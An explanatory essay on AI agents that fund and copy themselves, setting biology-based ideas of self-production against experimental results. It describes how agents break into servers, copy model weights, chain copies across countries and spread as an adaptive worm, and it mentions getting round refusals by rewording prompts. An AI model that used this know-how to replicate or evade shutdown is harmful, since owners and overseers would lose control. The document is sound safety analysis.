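# Self-funding, self-copying AI agents: self-production, self-legislation and loss of control

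## What does it mean to say that an AI agent keeps itself going?

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it act over many steps, using tools, accounts and other software. Almost all agents run only as long as a person or company pays for them. But developers have begun to build agents that hold money, earn more online and spend it on computing. In tests, agents have also set up working copies of themselves on other machines without human help. An agent that did all of this reliably could keep running after the person who launched it lost interest or disappeared.

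People who write about such agents tend to use words for living things. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) refers to an agent's "survival", "reproduction" and "offspring". These words may be harmless shorthand, or they may imply a claim that nobody has argued for, since in biology a thing that survives and reproduces also builds its own body, and in moral philosophy a being that governs itself has a standing that a tool lacks. Deciding which is the case requires knowing what such an agent consists of.

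### The parts of an agent

The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights to correct the network's mistakes. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep it on their own machines and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive text in reply.

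A language model produces text, and a program around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into actions. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe how this works in four early agents they built on GPT-4 and Claude. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that states a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and lists the kinds of action available. The model writes some reasoning and then a command. The scaffold runs the command on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), adds the command and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model for the next step.

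If the scaffold stops, the agent stops, however capable the model. One of the four agents had the task of making sure that the scaffold would restart after a crash. To test its restart script, it issued a command to kill a process with "scaffolding" in its name. The agent would have shut itself off if the real scaffold had been running on that machine, but only a dummy scaffold was.

Since a model carries nothing over from one session to the next, the scaffold also has to store whatever the agent will need later. OpenClaw, a free scaffold that spread very quickly in early 2026, stores this in plain text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group at Northeastern University that runs several such agents, lists a file for the agent's personality and values, one for long-term memory, an operating manual, a log for each day and notes on tools. The agent can edit all of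 these files. The model is replaceable, and some of the lab's agents run on Anthropic's Claude while others run on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A timer prompts the agent about every half hour, even if nobody has written to it.

To do anything beyond its own machine, an agent needs credentials, which are the passwords and access keys for email, hosting and any other services it uses. A cryptocurrency wallet is a credential too. As Qu and colleagues point out, whoever holds the wallet's cryptographic key controls the money in it, without needing an account tied to a verified human identity. The agent also needs a host, usually a rented share of a server in a data centre, and the host needs electricity, cooling and a network.

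### Copying the weights and copying the scaffold

When an agent "copies itself", whether the copy still needs an AI company depends on which of these parts are copied. If the agent copies the weights along with the scaffold and its files, the new machine holds the whole model, and the copy can run without any AI company's services. If it copies only the scaffold and its files, the copy still has to call a company's model over the internet. An agent built on a closed model can copy only its scaffold and files unless it steals the weights, because they have never been on its machine.

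*Personality self replicators*, a March 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives figures for the difference. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another come to about 50 kilobytes. With history and to-do lists, the total might reach a megabyte, which would take about a second to upload over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up a terabyte, a million times as much, and uploading it over the same connection would take more than nine days. In the post's example of a scaffold copy, a woman tells her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. The agent uses her account at a hosting company to rent a virtual server, downloads OpenClaw there, transfers its personality files and starts the program.

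The two kinds of copy also need different machines. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models for a tendency to replicate. Each open model had four high-end graphics chips and 256 gigabytes of memory, while agents on closed models had 32 gigabytes and no graphics chip, since the model ran elsewhere. The paper defines self-replication as an agent reproducing its weights, code and runtime environment on other machines without supervision. But it also counts copies made by the closed-model agents, which included only the agent system and its configuration. A figure for "self-replication" can therefore mean quite different things, depending on whether any weights were copied.

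A scaffold-only copy is quick and easy to make, but if the model company refuses its calls, the agent has to switch to another model or stop. *Personality self replicators* still predicts that this kind of spread will come first, because it takes so little skill, and compares the danger to that of computer viruses. It argues that copies that take their weights along would be a more severe threat, partly because a model would already have to be very capable to steal and move its own weights. It credits the earliest description of the scaffold-only case to RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute.

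### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The standard name for the worry comes from Kinniment and colleagues, who worked at METR, a non-profit formerly called ARC Evals that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, date the proposal to July 2023; the paper as it now stands is from December of that year. A system is capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

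- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else of value it holds, into extra computing power;
- set up its weights and scaffold on further machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a plan is not working and switch to a different one.

The definition combines getting resources, copying and adapting, and there is some reason to group them. A copy with no income stops running when it can't pay its bills. If an agent has money but no copies, one company can shut it down by switching off its server. Adapting would let the agent keep earning and copying after websites changed their rules or someone tried to stop it.

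The requirements do not include escaping from a developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights. They do not include a motive either, because the researchers were measuring what agents could do regardless of their inclinations. The prompt for one agent gave it the ultimate goal to "gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible", and when a model refused a task, the researchers replaced the refusal with a sentence announcing a plan and let the run continue. Anthropic later used a variant that, according to Pan and colleagues, puts more emphasis on hacking and deception.

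Agents in 2023 completed only the easiest of the twelve test tasks. Later agents do far better, but the reason for the threshold has not changed. Once a system can do everything on the list, anyone estimating the harm it might cause has to allow for years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

The 2023 definition lists abilities to test for, while Qu and colleagues describe a system in operation. Their "self-sovereign agent" works without real-time oversight and obtains enough resources to run without a fixed human sponsor. It moves or copies itself so that no single party can easily shut it down. It also changes its methods as conditions change, but Qu and colleagues assume that the developer sets its top-level objective, which might be long-term survival or steady revenue, and that the agent never rewrites it.

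### A hypothetical agent

The arguments about such systems are easier to judge against one case with definite parts. Suppose that a developer launches an agent to sell small programming jobs, such as fixing a bug in a web shop or writing a script that tidies a spreadsheet, and then stops paying attention to it. Call it the jobbing agent. It has:

- an open-weight language model, with the file of weights on the agent's own disk;
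- a scaffold that passes job offers to the model, runs and tests the code that comes back, and delivers it to the customer;
- text files with records of past jobs, notes on which kinds of work lose money, and the developer's standing instruction to keep running and keep earning;
- credentials for a freelance marketplace, an email account and a hosting company;
- a cryptocurrency wallet, which takes in the fees and pays the bills;
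- a rented server with the graphics chips that the model needs;
- the power supply, cooling and network of the data centre where the server stands.

When the wallet holds enough, the agent rents a second server, installs the model and the scaffold there, transfers its files and starts a second instance. Because the model is open-weight, no AI company can stop the agent by refusing its API calls. The agent also doesn't need to steal anything or upload a terabyte, because the new server can download the weights from wherever the model's developer published them. The drawback is that open-weight models are somewhat weaker. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put them 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

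### Four things that people call autonomy

Most people would call the jobbing agent autonomous, but the word has several meanings that are easy to confuse, and at least four of them need separate names. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) equates autonomy with self-government and, for AI, with the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. But a system can lack a supervisor without governing itself in any demanding sense, as a thermostat in an empty house does.

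An AI system has engineering autonomy if it can operate for long periods without human intervention, whatever the source of its goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, give the example of a self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system proposes experiments, robots carry them out, and the results inform the next proposals. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "weak autonomy" for a similar capacity, the ability to choose the means to a goal that comes from outside the system.

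Self-maintenance means acting to preserve the conditions one needs to keep operating. The Bau Lab reports that after a restart removed software its agents needed for browsing, the agents identified the missing libraries, installed them and wrote a startup script to prevent a recurrence.

Self-production, or autopoiesis, is a stronger notion. The processes of a self-producing system continually make the components that carry out those same processes. A bacterium, for example, builds the enzymes and membrane that it needs to build anything at all. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes an organism as sustaining itself while "producing and maintaining the very components that realize it". *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) says that a Mars rover or a self-driving car has behavioural autonomy, meaning that it acts by itself, while an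 organism also has constitutive autonomy, because it keeps synthesising its own body.

Self-legislation, an idea that goes back to Immanuel Kant, means binding oneself to a principle that one recognises as a reason and could examine. A person legislates for herself when she asks whether promises should bind her, concludes that they should, and then keeps a difficult promise. Whether she legislates for herself doesn't depend on how long she survives or what she can build.

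*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* arranges these on a single scale, from acting toward external goals to making and revising goals. Self-production has no obvious place on that scale, since a bacterium makes its own parts but examines no principles. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil instead group self-driving machines with self-regulating organisms because both are able "to continue going by itself". This grouping is accurate and works for their purpose, which is to define agency without presupposing life or consciousness, but it leaves out the main point of dispute about the jobbing agent. Installing a missing library and making the computer that the library runs on are both ways of keeping a program going, but software agents have done only the first.

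Enactivists insist most on this difference. They are philosophers and cognitive scientists who draw on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela and trace the mind to the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. They disagree about machine autonomy. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes a strict camp, which ties autonomy to metabolism and so tends to deny it to present artificial systems, from a softer one, which allows for synthetic forms of self-maintenance.

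The jobbing agent has engineering autonomy by construction, and it maintains itself at least to some degree by paying its hosting bill. Does it also produce itself, or does it only buy what other people produce? If it does keep itself going, does that make it self-legislating, even though a developer gave it the instruction to keep going? And does the fear of losing control of such agents rest on self-production, self-legislation, or neither?

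## What do enactivists require of a system that produces itself?

Whether the jobbing agent produces itself depends on what counts as production. Enactivists have written several definitions over about fifty years without settling on one, and the later definitions mostly repair gaps that their authors saw in the earlier ones. The usual starting point is two short sections of Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790).

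### Kant's tree and watch

Kant asks when we have grounds to call a thing in nature a purpose. He imagines someone who arrives in a country that seems uninhabited and finds a regular hexagon traced in the sand. Wind, sea and animals are very unlikely to have made it, so the visitor concludes that someone with the idea of a hexagon drew it. The hexagon's purpose comes from whoever drew it. Organisms look just as purposive, but their purpose doesn't come from an outside maker. Kant provisionally suggests that a thing is a "natural purpose" if it is "both cause and effect of itself".

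Kant's example is a tree. A tree generates other trees of its species, so the species keeps producing itself. The individual tree also produces itself by growing. Kant distinguishes this from merely getting bigger, because the tree turns what it absorbs into a kind of material that nothing outside it could supply. Its parts also sustain one another. The tree produces its leaves, but it dies if it repeatedly loses them.

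Kant sets two requirements for a system that produces itself. The first is that each part must depend, for its existence and its form, on its relation to the whole. A watch meets this requirement, since each gear is there because of what the whole watch is supposed to do. The second is that the parts must produce one another, which a watch doesn't meet. One gear moves another but doesn't make it, and a watch can't replace its missing parts, repair itself or make other watches. Its cause is a watchmaker outside it. Kant says a machine has only "motive force", while an organism also has "formative force", which it passes on to matter that lacks it.

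On this account, a thing can produce itself even if it needs supplies from outside. The tree gets all its ingredients from its surroundings, and Kant is interested in what it does with them. Reproduction alone is not enough, since it is only one of the ways in which the tree is its own cause.

Kant thought that people cannot make sense of organisms without treating them as purposes, but he took this as a rule for investigating organisms, not as knowledge of how nature works. The enactivists kept his idea that an organism's parts produce one another, but dropped much of his caution. Kant's account of moral autonomy is separate and does not apply to trees.

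### Autopoiesis and operational closure

In Santiago in the early 1970s, Maturana and Varela redescribed the circle in terms of cell biology and called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, proposed that living things belong to a general class of autopoietic systems. Varela later put the definition in a compact form, which Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, repeat. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make and break down components, and these components:

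1. continually regenerate the network that produces them;
2. make the system a distinguishable unit in the domain in which they exist.

The standard example is a single cell. Its metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients of metabolism close enough together for the reactions to continue, so neither would last without the other. The definition does not include genes or reproduction, so a cell that never divides is still autopoietic as long as it lives.

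The 1974 paper also included a computer simulation of a minimal case. In it, a catalyst joins particles of a raw material into links, and the links bond into a chain that can close around the catalyst. Links also decay, but the enclosure persists if new links fill the gaps in time.

A car factory, by contrast, runs continuously and makes complicated objects, but it produces cars rather than itself. Enactivists call such a system "allopoietic". *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, an online compendium of the school's terms, defines this as a system whose operation results in something other than the maintenance of its own defining organisation.

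Autopoiesis fits cells well, but a nervous system doesn't manufacture neurons the way a cell manufactures enzymes. In his 1979 book *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, Varela therefore generalised the idea, keeping the circular dependence but dropping the requirement of production. In this wider sense, a system is autonomous if its processes depend on one another to occur at all and together mark the system off as a unit. This is operational closure, and autopoiesis is the special case in which the processes make physical components. "Closed" means that each process depends on others in the system, though the system can also depend on things outside it, as a cell depends on food.

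Varela contrasted autonomy with "allonomy", or control from outside. He used "self-law" to mean only that an autonomous system's behaviour follows from its own makeup, whether or not the system can examine a principle.

The wider definition is much easier to satisfy. If two programs run on one machine and each restarts the other whenever it crashes, each enables the other to continue. They therefore come close to operational closure, though neither has made any part of the machine. Someone who says that an AI agent is "autonomous in Varela's sense" may mean either the wider or the narrower definition. *Closure, causal*, a survey of the concept, reports growing agreement that closure is central to understanding organisms, but no agreement on a single definition of it.

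### Precariousness and purpose

Maturana and Varela's definition describes how an organism is put together. Weber and Varela wanted to conclude from this that an organism has purposes of its own, which Kant had thought nobody could know. They relied on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who had treated metabolism as the defining feature of life.

Jonas observed that an organism constantly exchanges its matter and remains the same individual only by doing so. Unlike a stone, which persists without doing anything, an organism has to keep working to exist, and it falls apart if the work stops. Jonas calls its existence its "own achievement". Enactivists call this dependence on constant activity precariousness. Computers lack it. Montévil and Mossio (2015) remark in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* that a computer's components do not disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart.

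Weber and Varela derive two kinds of purpose from this. First, an organism's activity is directed at maintaining its own identity, since otherwise it would soon cease to exist. Second, its surroundings take on a meaning according to whether they help or harm it. For example, sucrose's physical properties explain why it can form a gradient in water and cross a cell membrane, but it is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium's metabolism uses it. Weber and Varela therefore distinguish an organism's environment, which is the physical influences that reach it, from its world, which is those influences as they matter to its survival. A standard of good and bad that arises in this way is called a viability norm.

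Enactivists defend the claim that a bacterium has a purpose of its own partly by appealing to experience. They argue that human beings, being alive, know from their own case what it is to want to go on, and so can recognise the same thing in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. This is the weakest step in their argument, since people also see striving in things that have none. *Living systems*, which defends the older autopoietic theory against the enactivists who built on it, argues that the dynamics of organisms and environments give no grounds for talking about goals. On that view natural phenomena, including the behaviour of bacteria, simply occur, without purposes or intentions. One can therefore accept the whole account of self-production and still deny that it creates norms.

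*On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) raises a different objection, that some non-living processes appear to meet the definition. In autocatalysis, for instance, the product of a chemical reaction speeds up the reaction that makes it, so production is circular even though no organism is involved. Either such chemistry has purposes, which few people would accept, or the definition leaves something out.

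### Why Di Paolo added adaptivity

Di Paolo (2005) argues in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* that autopoiesis doesn't distinguish between doing well and doing badly. A cell either maintains its organisation or has lost it, so a cell close to death is as autopoietic as a thriving one. But Weber and Varela's bacterium is supposed to find some places better than others, and a standard that only separates alive from dead can't account for that.

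Imagine two cells that each start with 50 units of energy and die if they drop below 10. Food runs short. The first cell carries on as before, falls to 20, and survives because food happens to return. The second detects the decline at 35, slows its growth and moves elsewhere, so its energy levels off. Both cells were autopoietic throughout. The first was robust, in that the shortage was too small to kill it, while the second responded to the shortage before it became dangerous.

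Di Paolo calls the second cell's capacity adaptivity. He pictures the conditions under which a system can survive as a region whose edge is the "boundary of viability". No organism can respond to every threat, but in some circumstances an adaptive system can distinguish changes that carry it towards the edge from changes that carry it away, and it acts to reverse the first kind or at least slow them. Adaptivity allows conditions to be bad for a system by degrees. A falling energy store is bad for the cell before it is fatal, and the cell changes its behaviour in response.

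An adaptive system has to regulate something on which its own continued existence depends, so ordinary feedback control is not enough. A thermostat detects that a room is getting cold and corrects it, but the thermostat would survive the cold. The temperature matters to the people who installed it. Moreno and Mossio adopted a version of this requirement in their 2015 book on biological autonomy. They count a system as autonomous only if it has closure and can also adapt how it interacts with its surroundings.

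### Closure of constraints

Di Paolo's addition leaves the circle itself rather vague, which Montévil and Mossio criticise. According to autopoietic theory, organisms are open to matter and energy but closed in their organisation. The theory does not specify which constituents form the closed loop. Without that, it is hard to say how a cell differs from the water cycle, in which rain fills lakes, lake water evaporates and forms clouds, and clouds produce rain.

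Their solution is to separate processes from constraints. A process is a change in which some A becomes some B: a chemical reaction, say, or the movement of oxygen from lungs to tissue. A constraint is a structure that channels the change without being used up in it. Formally, C is a constraint on the process A → B at a timescale τ if it meets two conditions:

1. at timescale τ, A becomes B differently when C acts on the process than when it does not;
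2. the features of C that make this difference stay the same through the process at that timescale.

An enzyme satisfies both conditions. It speeds up a reaction that would otherwise take far too long, and although it briefly changes shape as it binds to the reacting molecule, it is back in its original state when the reaction is over. Blood vessels are a larger example. Without them oxygen would only diffuse, but they carry it close to every cell, and their layout does not change in the time oxygen takes to travel from the lungs. The sugar that a cell burns affects the reaction but fails the second condition because the reaction consumes it, so it is an input.

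The definition has to include a timescale because no biological constraint lasts for ever. Enzymes decay over hours or days, and the body rebuilds its vessels over longer periods. Because constraints have to be replaced, one can depend on another. A constraint C₁ at timescale τ₁ depends on C₂ if, at some timescale τ₂, C₂ is a constraint on a process that produces the features C₁ needs to act as a constraint. For example, a ribosome, the cell's protein-building machine, assembles an enzyme by following a strand of messenger RNA. Neither the ribosome nor the strand is consumed, so both are constraints on the enzyme's production, and the enzyme depends on them.

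This relation requires more than working in sequence. On an assembly line, the second machine processes what the first delivers and would stand idle if the first broke down, but the first doesn't build or repair the second. In Montévil and Mossio's terms, the dependence is between processes rather than between constraints, and Kant's watch falls short for the same reason.

A set of constraints is closed when each member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. In a living cell, for example, ribosomes build the enzyme RNA polymerase, which is a protein, and RNA polymerase makes the RNA that ribosomes largely consist of. Each is a constraint on the production of the other, and the cell contains many more such links. A car engine has no such links, because its cylinders channel the expansion of hot gas but the expanding gas does nothing to make cylinders.

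The definition excludes the water cycle, since a lake that becomes vapour is an input and not a constraint. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, use the same idea to defend talk of purpose. They argue that a system determines itself only if it constrains itself through a network of parts that depend on one another, so a circle of causes is not enough. It is less clear how far this answers the worry about autocatalysis. A single molecule that speeds up its own production does not meet the definition, which requires dependence on another member. But a mixture of several molecules, each catalysing production of the next, seems to meet it without being alive. Montévil and Mossio leave open whether some complex chemical systems have closure, and they do not offer closure as a definition of life.

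Closure in this sense also tolerates a good deal of outside help. Each constraint must get some of its upkeep from within the set, but nothing says that it must get all of it there, and every organism relies on things it does not make. (How much reliance is too much is a question that viruses raise as well as software.)

### Agency, and a bacterium in sugar

A system might produce itself and still do very little. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) gave three further conditions for a system to act: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is the easiest example to follow.

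A system has individuality when its own activity determines what belongs to it. A bacterium does this by producing itself, including the rotating filaments it swims with. The objects on a desk, by contrast, form a system only because an observer groups them together.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of some of the interaction between it and its surroundings. The bacterium and the water constantly push on each other. If a current carries the cell into a patch of sugar, the current is the source of that movement. When the cell swims, however, it spends its own energy to turn its filaments, and it modulates its movement in response to what it meets. Many bacteria alternate between swimming straight and tumbling into a random new direction. They delay the next tumble while the sugar concentration is rising, so on average they drift towards more sugar.

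The last condition, normativity, is that the activity can go well or badly by the system's own standard, which is not true of a stone rolling downhill. Suppose the water contains a molecule that triggers the bacterium's sugar receptors but that the bacterium can't digest. It swims up the gradient as efficiently as it would for sugar, and starves at the top. The swimming has failed, regardless of anyone's wishes, because it didn't support the metabolism that powers it.

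Barandiaran and his co-authors combine the three into one definition. An agent is an "autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment" and thereby helps to sustain itself. They think even very simple precursors of cells could qualify. They work out the definition on models of minimal life, then abstract from some of the details, and they state that this kind of organisation is not restricted to living organisms.

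López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object that accounts of this kind count too many things as agents. Flames, hurricanes and thermostats also persist or return to a stable state, and if that made them agents, the word would be useless. This seems too hasty as a criticism of the 2009 definition, since a thermostat does not produce its own individuality, and a candle flame, though it melts the wax it feeds on, doesn't adjust its behaviour when the wax runs low. But the objection is fair against anyone who requires regulation and forgets the first condition, which is easy to do with software. López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose a stricter requirement, that agency begins when a system adjusts its interactions with the environment in light of possible futures, and does so because of how it is organised.

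### Boundaries, molecules and programs

All of these definitions started from cells, and they carry over to software only if some features of cells turn out to be dispensable.

One possible requirement is a membrane. Weber and Varela treat it, along with metabolism, as a key term of the original theory. Without something to hold them together, a cell's molecules would drift apart and there would be no individual left to maintain. But Varela's wider notion of autonomy does not require a membrane, and Montévil and Mossio propose to draw the boundary by closure itself. A structure belongs to the system if it is part of the closed set of constraints, wherever it is located. Weber and Varela also concede that an animal's body as a whole is not autopoietic in the way that a cell is, because it does not build itself on the same principles. They trace the animal's identity to its nervous system instead.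 If a dog can be an individual on those terms, the lack of a membrane seems a poor reason to exclude a machine.

The choice matters a lot for the jobbing agent, whose parts are spread over a rented server, a wallet and accounts with several companies. A strict membrane requirement would rule the agent out. If the boundary can be organisational, deciding whether the agent qualifies requires finding out what maintains each part.

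A second question is whether the components have to be molecules. The definition suggests that they don't, since it mentions only components and "the domain in which they exist". The 1974 paper also describes its computer simulation as satisfying the conditions for autopoietic organisation. *Tutorial*, an online introduction to the school, explains that a living system was any system with autopoiesis "in the physical space", which would be an odd phrase if autopoiesis couldn't occur in any other space. On this reading, software could be autopoietic without being alive.

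Jonas gives the reason for resisting. For him an organism has something at stake because it depends on matter that will not hold its form unaided. The links in the simulation decay too, but only because a programmer wrote a rule that removes them. Without that rule they would last indefinitely. The simulation models precariousness, but if its enclosure collapses, the memory chips that store it are unharmed and anyone can run the program again from the start. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, likewise grounds agency in systems far from equilibrium, which need a constant flow of energy and matter to avoid running down. This excludes a purely simulated cell but not every machine. A robot that smelted metal and made its own replacement parts would be dealing with real flows and real decay, even with no biological molecules in it.

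The last dispute is over whether closure depends on what a system is made of. Defining closure as a pattern of dependence seems to imply that it doesn't, because such a pattern can be drawn as a diagram of arrows without specifying any material. López-Díaz and Gershenson partly support this view. They work with such diagrams, intend their framework to cover artificial as well as biological systems, and reject the idea that internal purpose alone could separate every organism from every possible machine. But they hold that a diagram cannot establish that a given system has the organisation it depicts. The diagram identifies candidates for each role, and physical evidence, including evidence from interventions, is then needed to show that these parts act, decay and are regenerated, each at its own pace.

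This position seems the most defensible. It allows closure in any material that can carry out the required processes, but some material must actually carry them out. A drawing of a cell can have all the right arrows, but it doesn't produce anything. Similarly, the developer of an AI agent can draw an arrow from "income" to "server" and another from "server" to "income", but whether those arrows stand for the regeneration of a constraint or for a purchase depends on what happens in the data centre.

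### Six tests

Few of these writers would require every item on the following list. The 1974 definition requires only the first two, Varela's wider notion of autonomy requires only the first, and sceptics about natural purposes would drop the fifth. Each item includes something one could check in a particular system.

- Closure: pick any part that channels what the system does, and find out what maintains it. Does the trail lead back to other parts of the system, and do any of them rely on this part in turn?
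- Production of components: does the system make or rebuild its parts from simpler material, or do they arrive finished?
- Precariousness: if the organisation stopped, would the parts run down, or could they sit in a cupboard until someone wanted them?
- Adaptivity: when conditions drift towards a breakdown, does the system detect the drift and act before the breakdown happens?
- Own norms: does the standard by which its actions succeed or fail come from what it needs in order to exist, or from a user or designer?
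- Being the source of its interactions: does the system itself change how it engages with its surroundings, or do the surroundings do all the changing?

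## How well can AI agents copy themselves today?

In tests, the best AI agents can now break into a weakly protected server and leave a working language model running on it in most of their attempts. This is far beyond the easy tasks that METR's agents managed in 2023. But researchers have given the agents very different amounts of help. Some gave the agent a login to the second machine, while others made it find its own way in. In several tests, the model that made the copy was different from the one left on the second machine, so strictly speaking it didn't copy itself.

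### Tests from 2023 to 2025

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for the ability to copy themselves. Its measure of this ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

In March 2025, Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested had copied themselves. They had told the agents to replicate and given them direct access to the target machine. One agent used a model with only 32 billion parameters (weights) and succeeded in 70% of its attempts. In the group's earlier experiments, the steps were routine for a system administrator, such as copying files, writing short scripts and checking for errors. A copy counted only if it could do what the original did, kept running and was separate from it.

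A month later, Black, Stickland and colleagues published the UK institute's RepliBench, which divides replication into four abilities: getting a model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on new computers, obtaining resources, and persisting on a machine for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. On 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This measure is generous because a real replicator has to get many steps right in a row. An agent that completed each of ten steps 90% of the time would finish all ten in about 35% of attempts. RepliBench did not test its tasks as one continuous run, and Black and colleagues concluded that the five models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

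### Breaking in and copying the whole model

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested breaking in and copying together. In a single prompt, they named a target server and told the agent to break into it and set up a full copy of the model and scaffold there. They gave the agent a general-purpose scaffold that let it run commands without asking permission. The target had suitable graphics chips, one easily exploited weakness and no other defences. The agent had to find the weakness, gain control of the server, transfer the weights, install the software that runs the model and start the model. A run counted as a success if the model on the target answered requests.

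The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model making the copy | Weights copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 of 124 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 25 of 26 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 of 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 of 59 | 16 (33%) |
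| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 of 43 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 50 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 of 127 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. With those runs included, GPT-5.4 drops from 33% to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B from 19% to 7%. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability, especially since the models refused inconsistently and a differently worded prompt could avoid a refusal. The samples are also small. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both scored 33%, but over only 48 and 36 runs, so either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

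Even so, the change between generations is too large to be chance. Claude went from 6% to 81% in nine months. The newest closed model in the test came out in March 2026, so later models can probably do better.

Nearly all of Claude's improvement came after the break-in. Each of the three Claude models took full control of the target in all its runs or all but one. But Opus 4 then transferred the weights in only 8 of 36 runs. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs but got a responding model in only 6. Opus 4.6 did both in 29 of the 35 runs in which it had control.

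Only these later steps are relevant to the jobbing agent, because it rents its second server and so controls it from the start. It also runs on an open-weight model, so the Qwen results are the closer comparison. Once it had control of the target, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 16 of 28 runs (57%), and Qwen3.5-122B did so in 9 of 30. In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of transferring them from the first machine, although the prompt had not suggested downloading them.

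Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one set of experiments, they saved the state of a server that an agent had just set up, loaded it as the new starting point and gave it another target. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, again leaving out refusals. Because the researchers restarted from a success each time, each figure is the chance of success at a single step. The chance of three successes in a row is roughly one in a thousand.

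The researchers then ran a chain of copies without restarts. They gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. Each target server had a different weakness. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help, and ended because the researchers stopped it. This kind of chain is therefore possible, but one run isn't enough to estimate how often it would work. If each step succeeded a third of the time, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts.

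A replicator with a low success rate could still spread, though, because a copy that fails can try again. A copy that tried every hour and succeeded 6% of the time would produce more than one new copy a day on average, as long as it kept finding suitable targets and nobody removed it.

### Spreading through a network

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so they stop spreading once people patch the flaws those attacks use. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to work out a different attack for each machine. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices, and left it alone for seven days each time. On average, it gained elevated access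 to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The copies reached an average of about five generations and a maximum of seven.

Most of those machines could not have run a language model without a graphics chip. When the worm took over a machine with one, it installed the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the rest of the agent, which sent its queries to an infected machine with a model. So some of the 20.4 copies were scaffold-only, but they relied on other infected machines instead of an AI company. No single machine controlled the worm.

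The worm's open-weight model was small enough to run on one graphics chip, and Guan and colleagues describe models of this size as poor at long tasks. Such models write faulty code, repeat attacks that have already failed and lose track of which machine they are connected to. The researchers compensated with an elaborate scaffold that divided the work into stages, stored what the agent had found and gave the model technical guidance when it needed it. Air and colleagues, by contrast, used general-purpose scaffolds not tuned for the task. The worm's success is therefore stronger evidence of what skilled people can build around a small model than of what such a model could do alone.

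### Household devices

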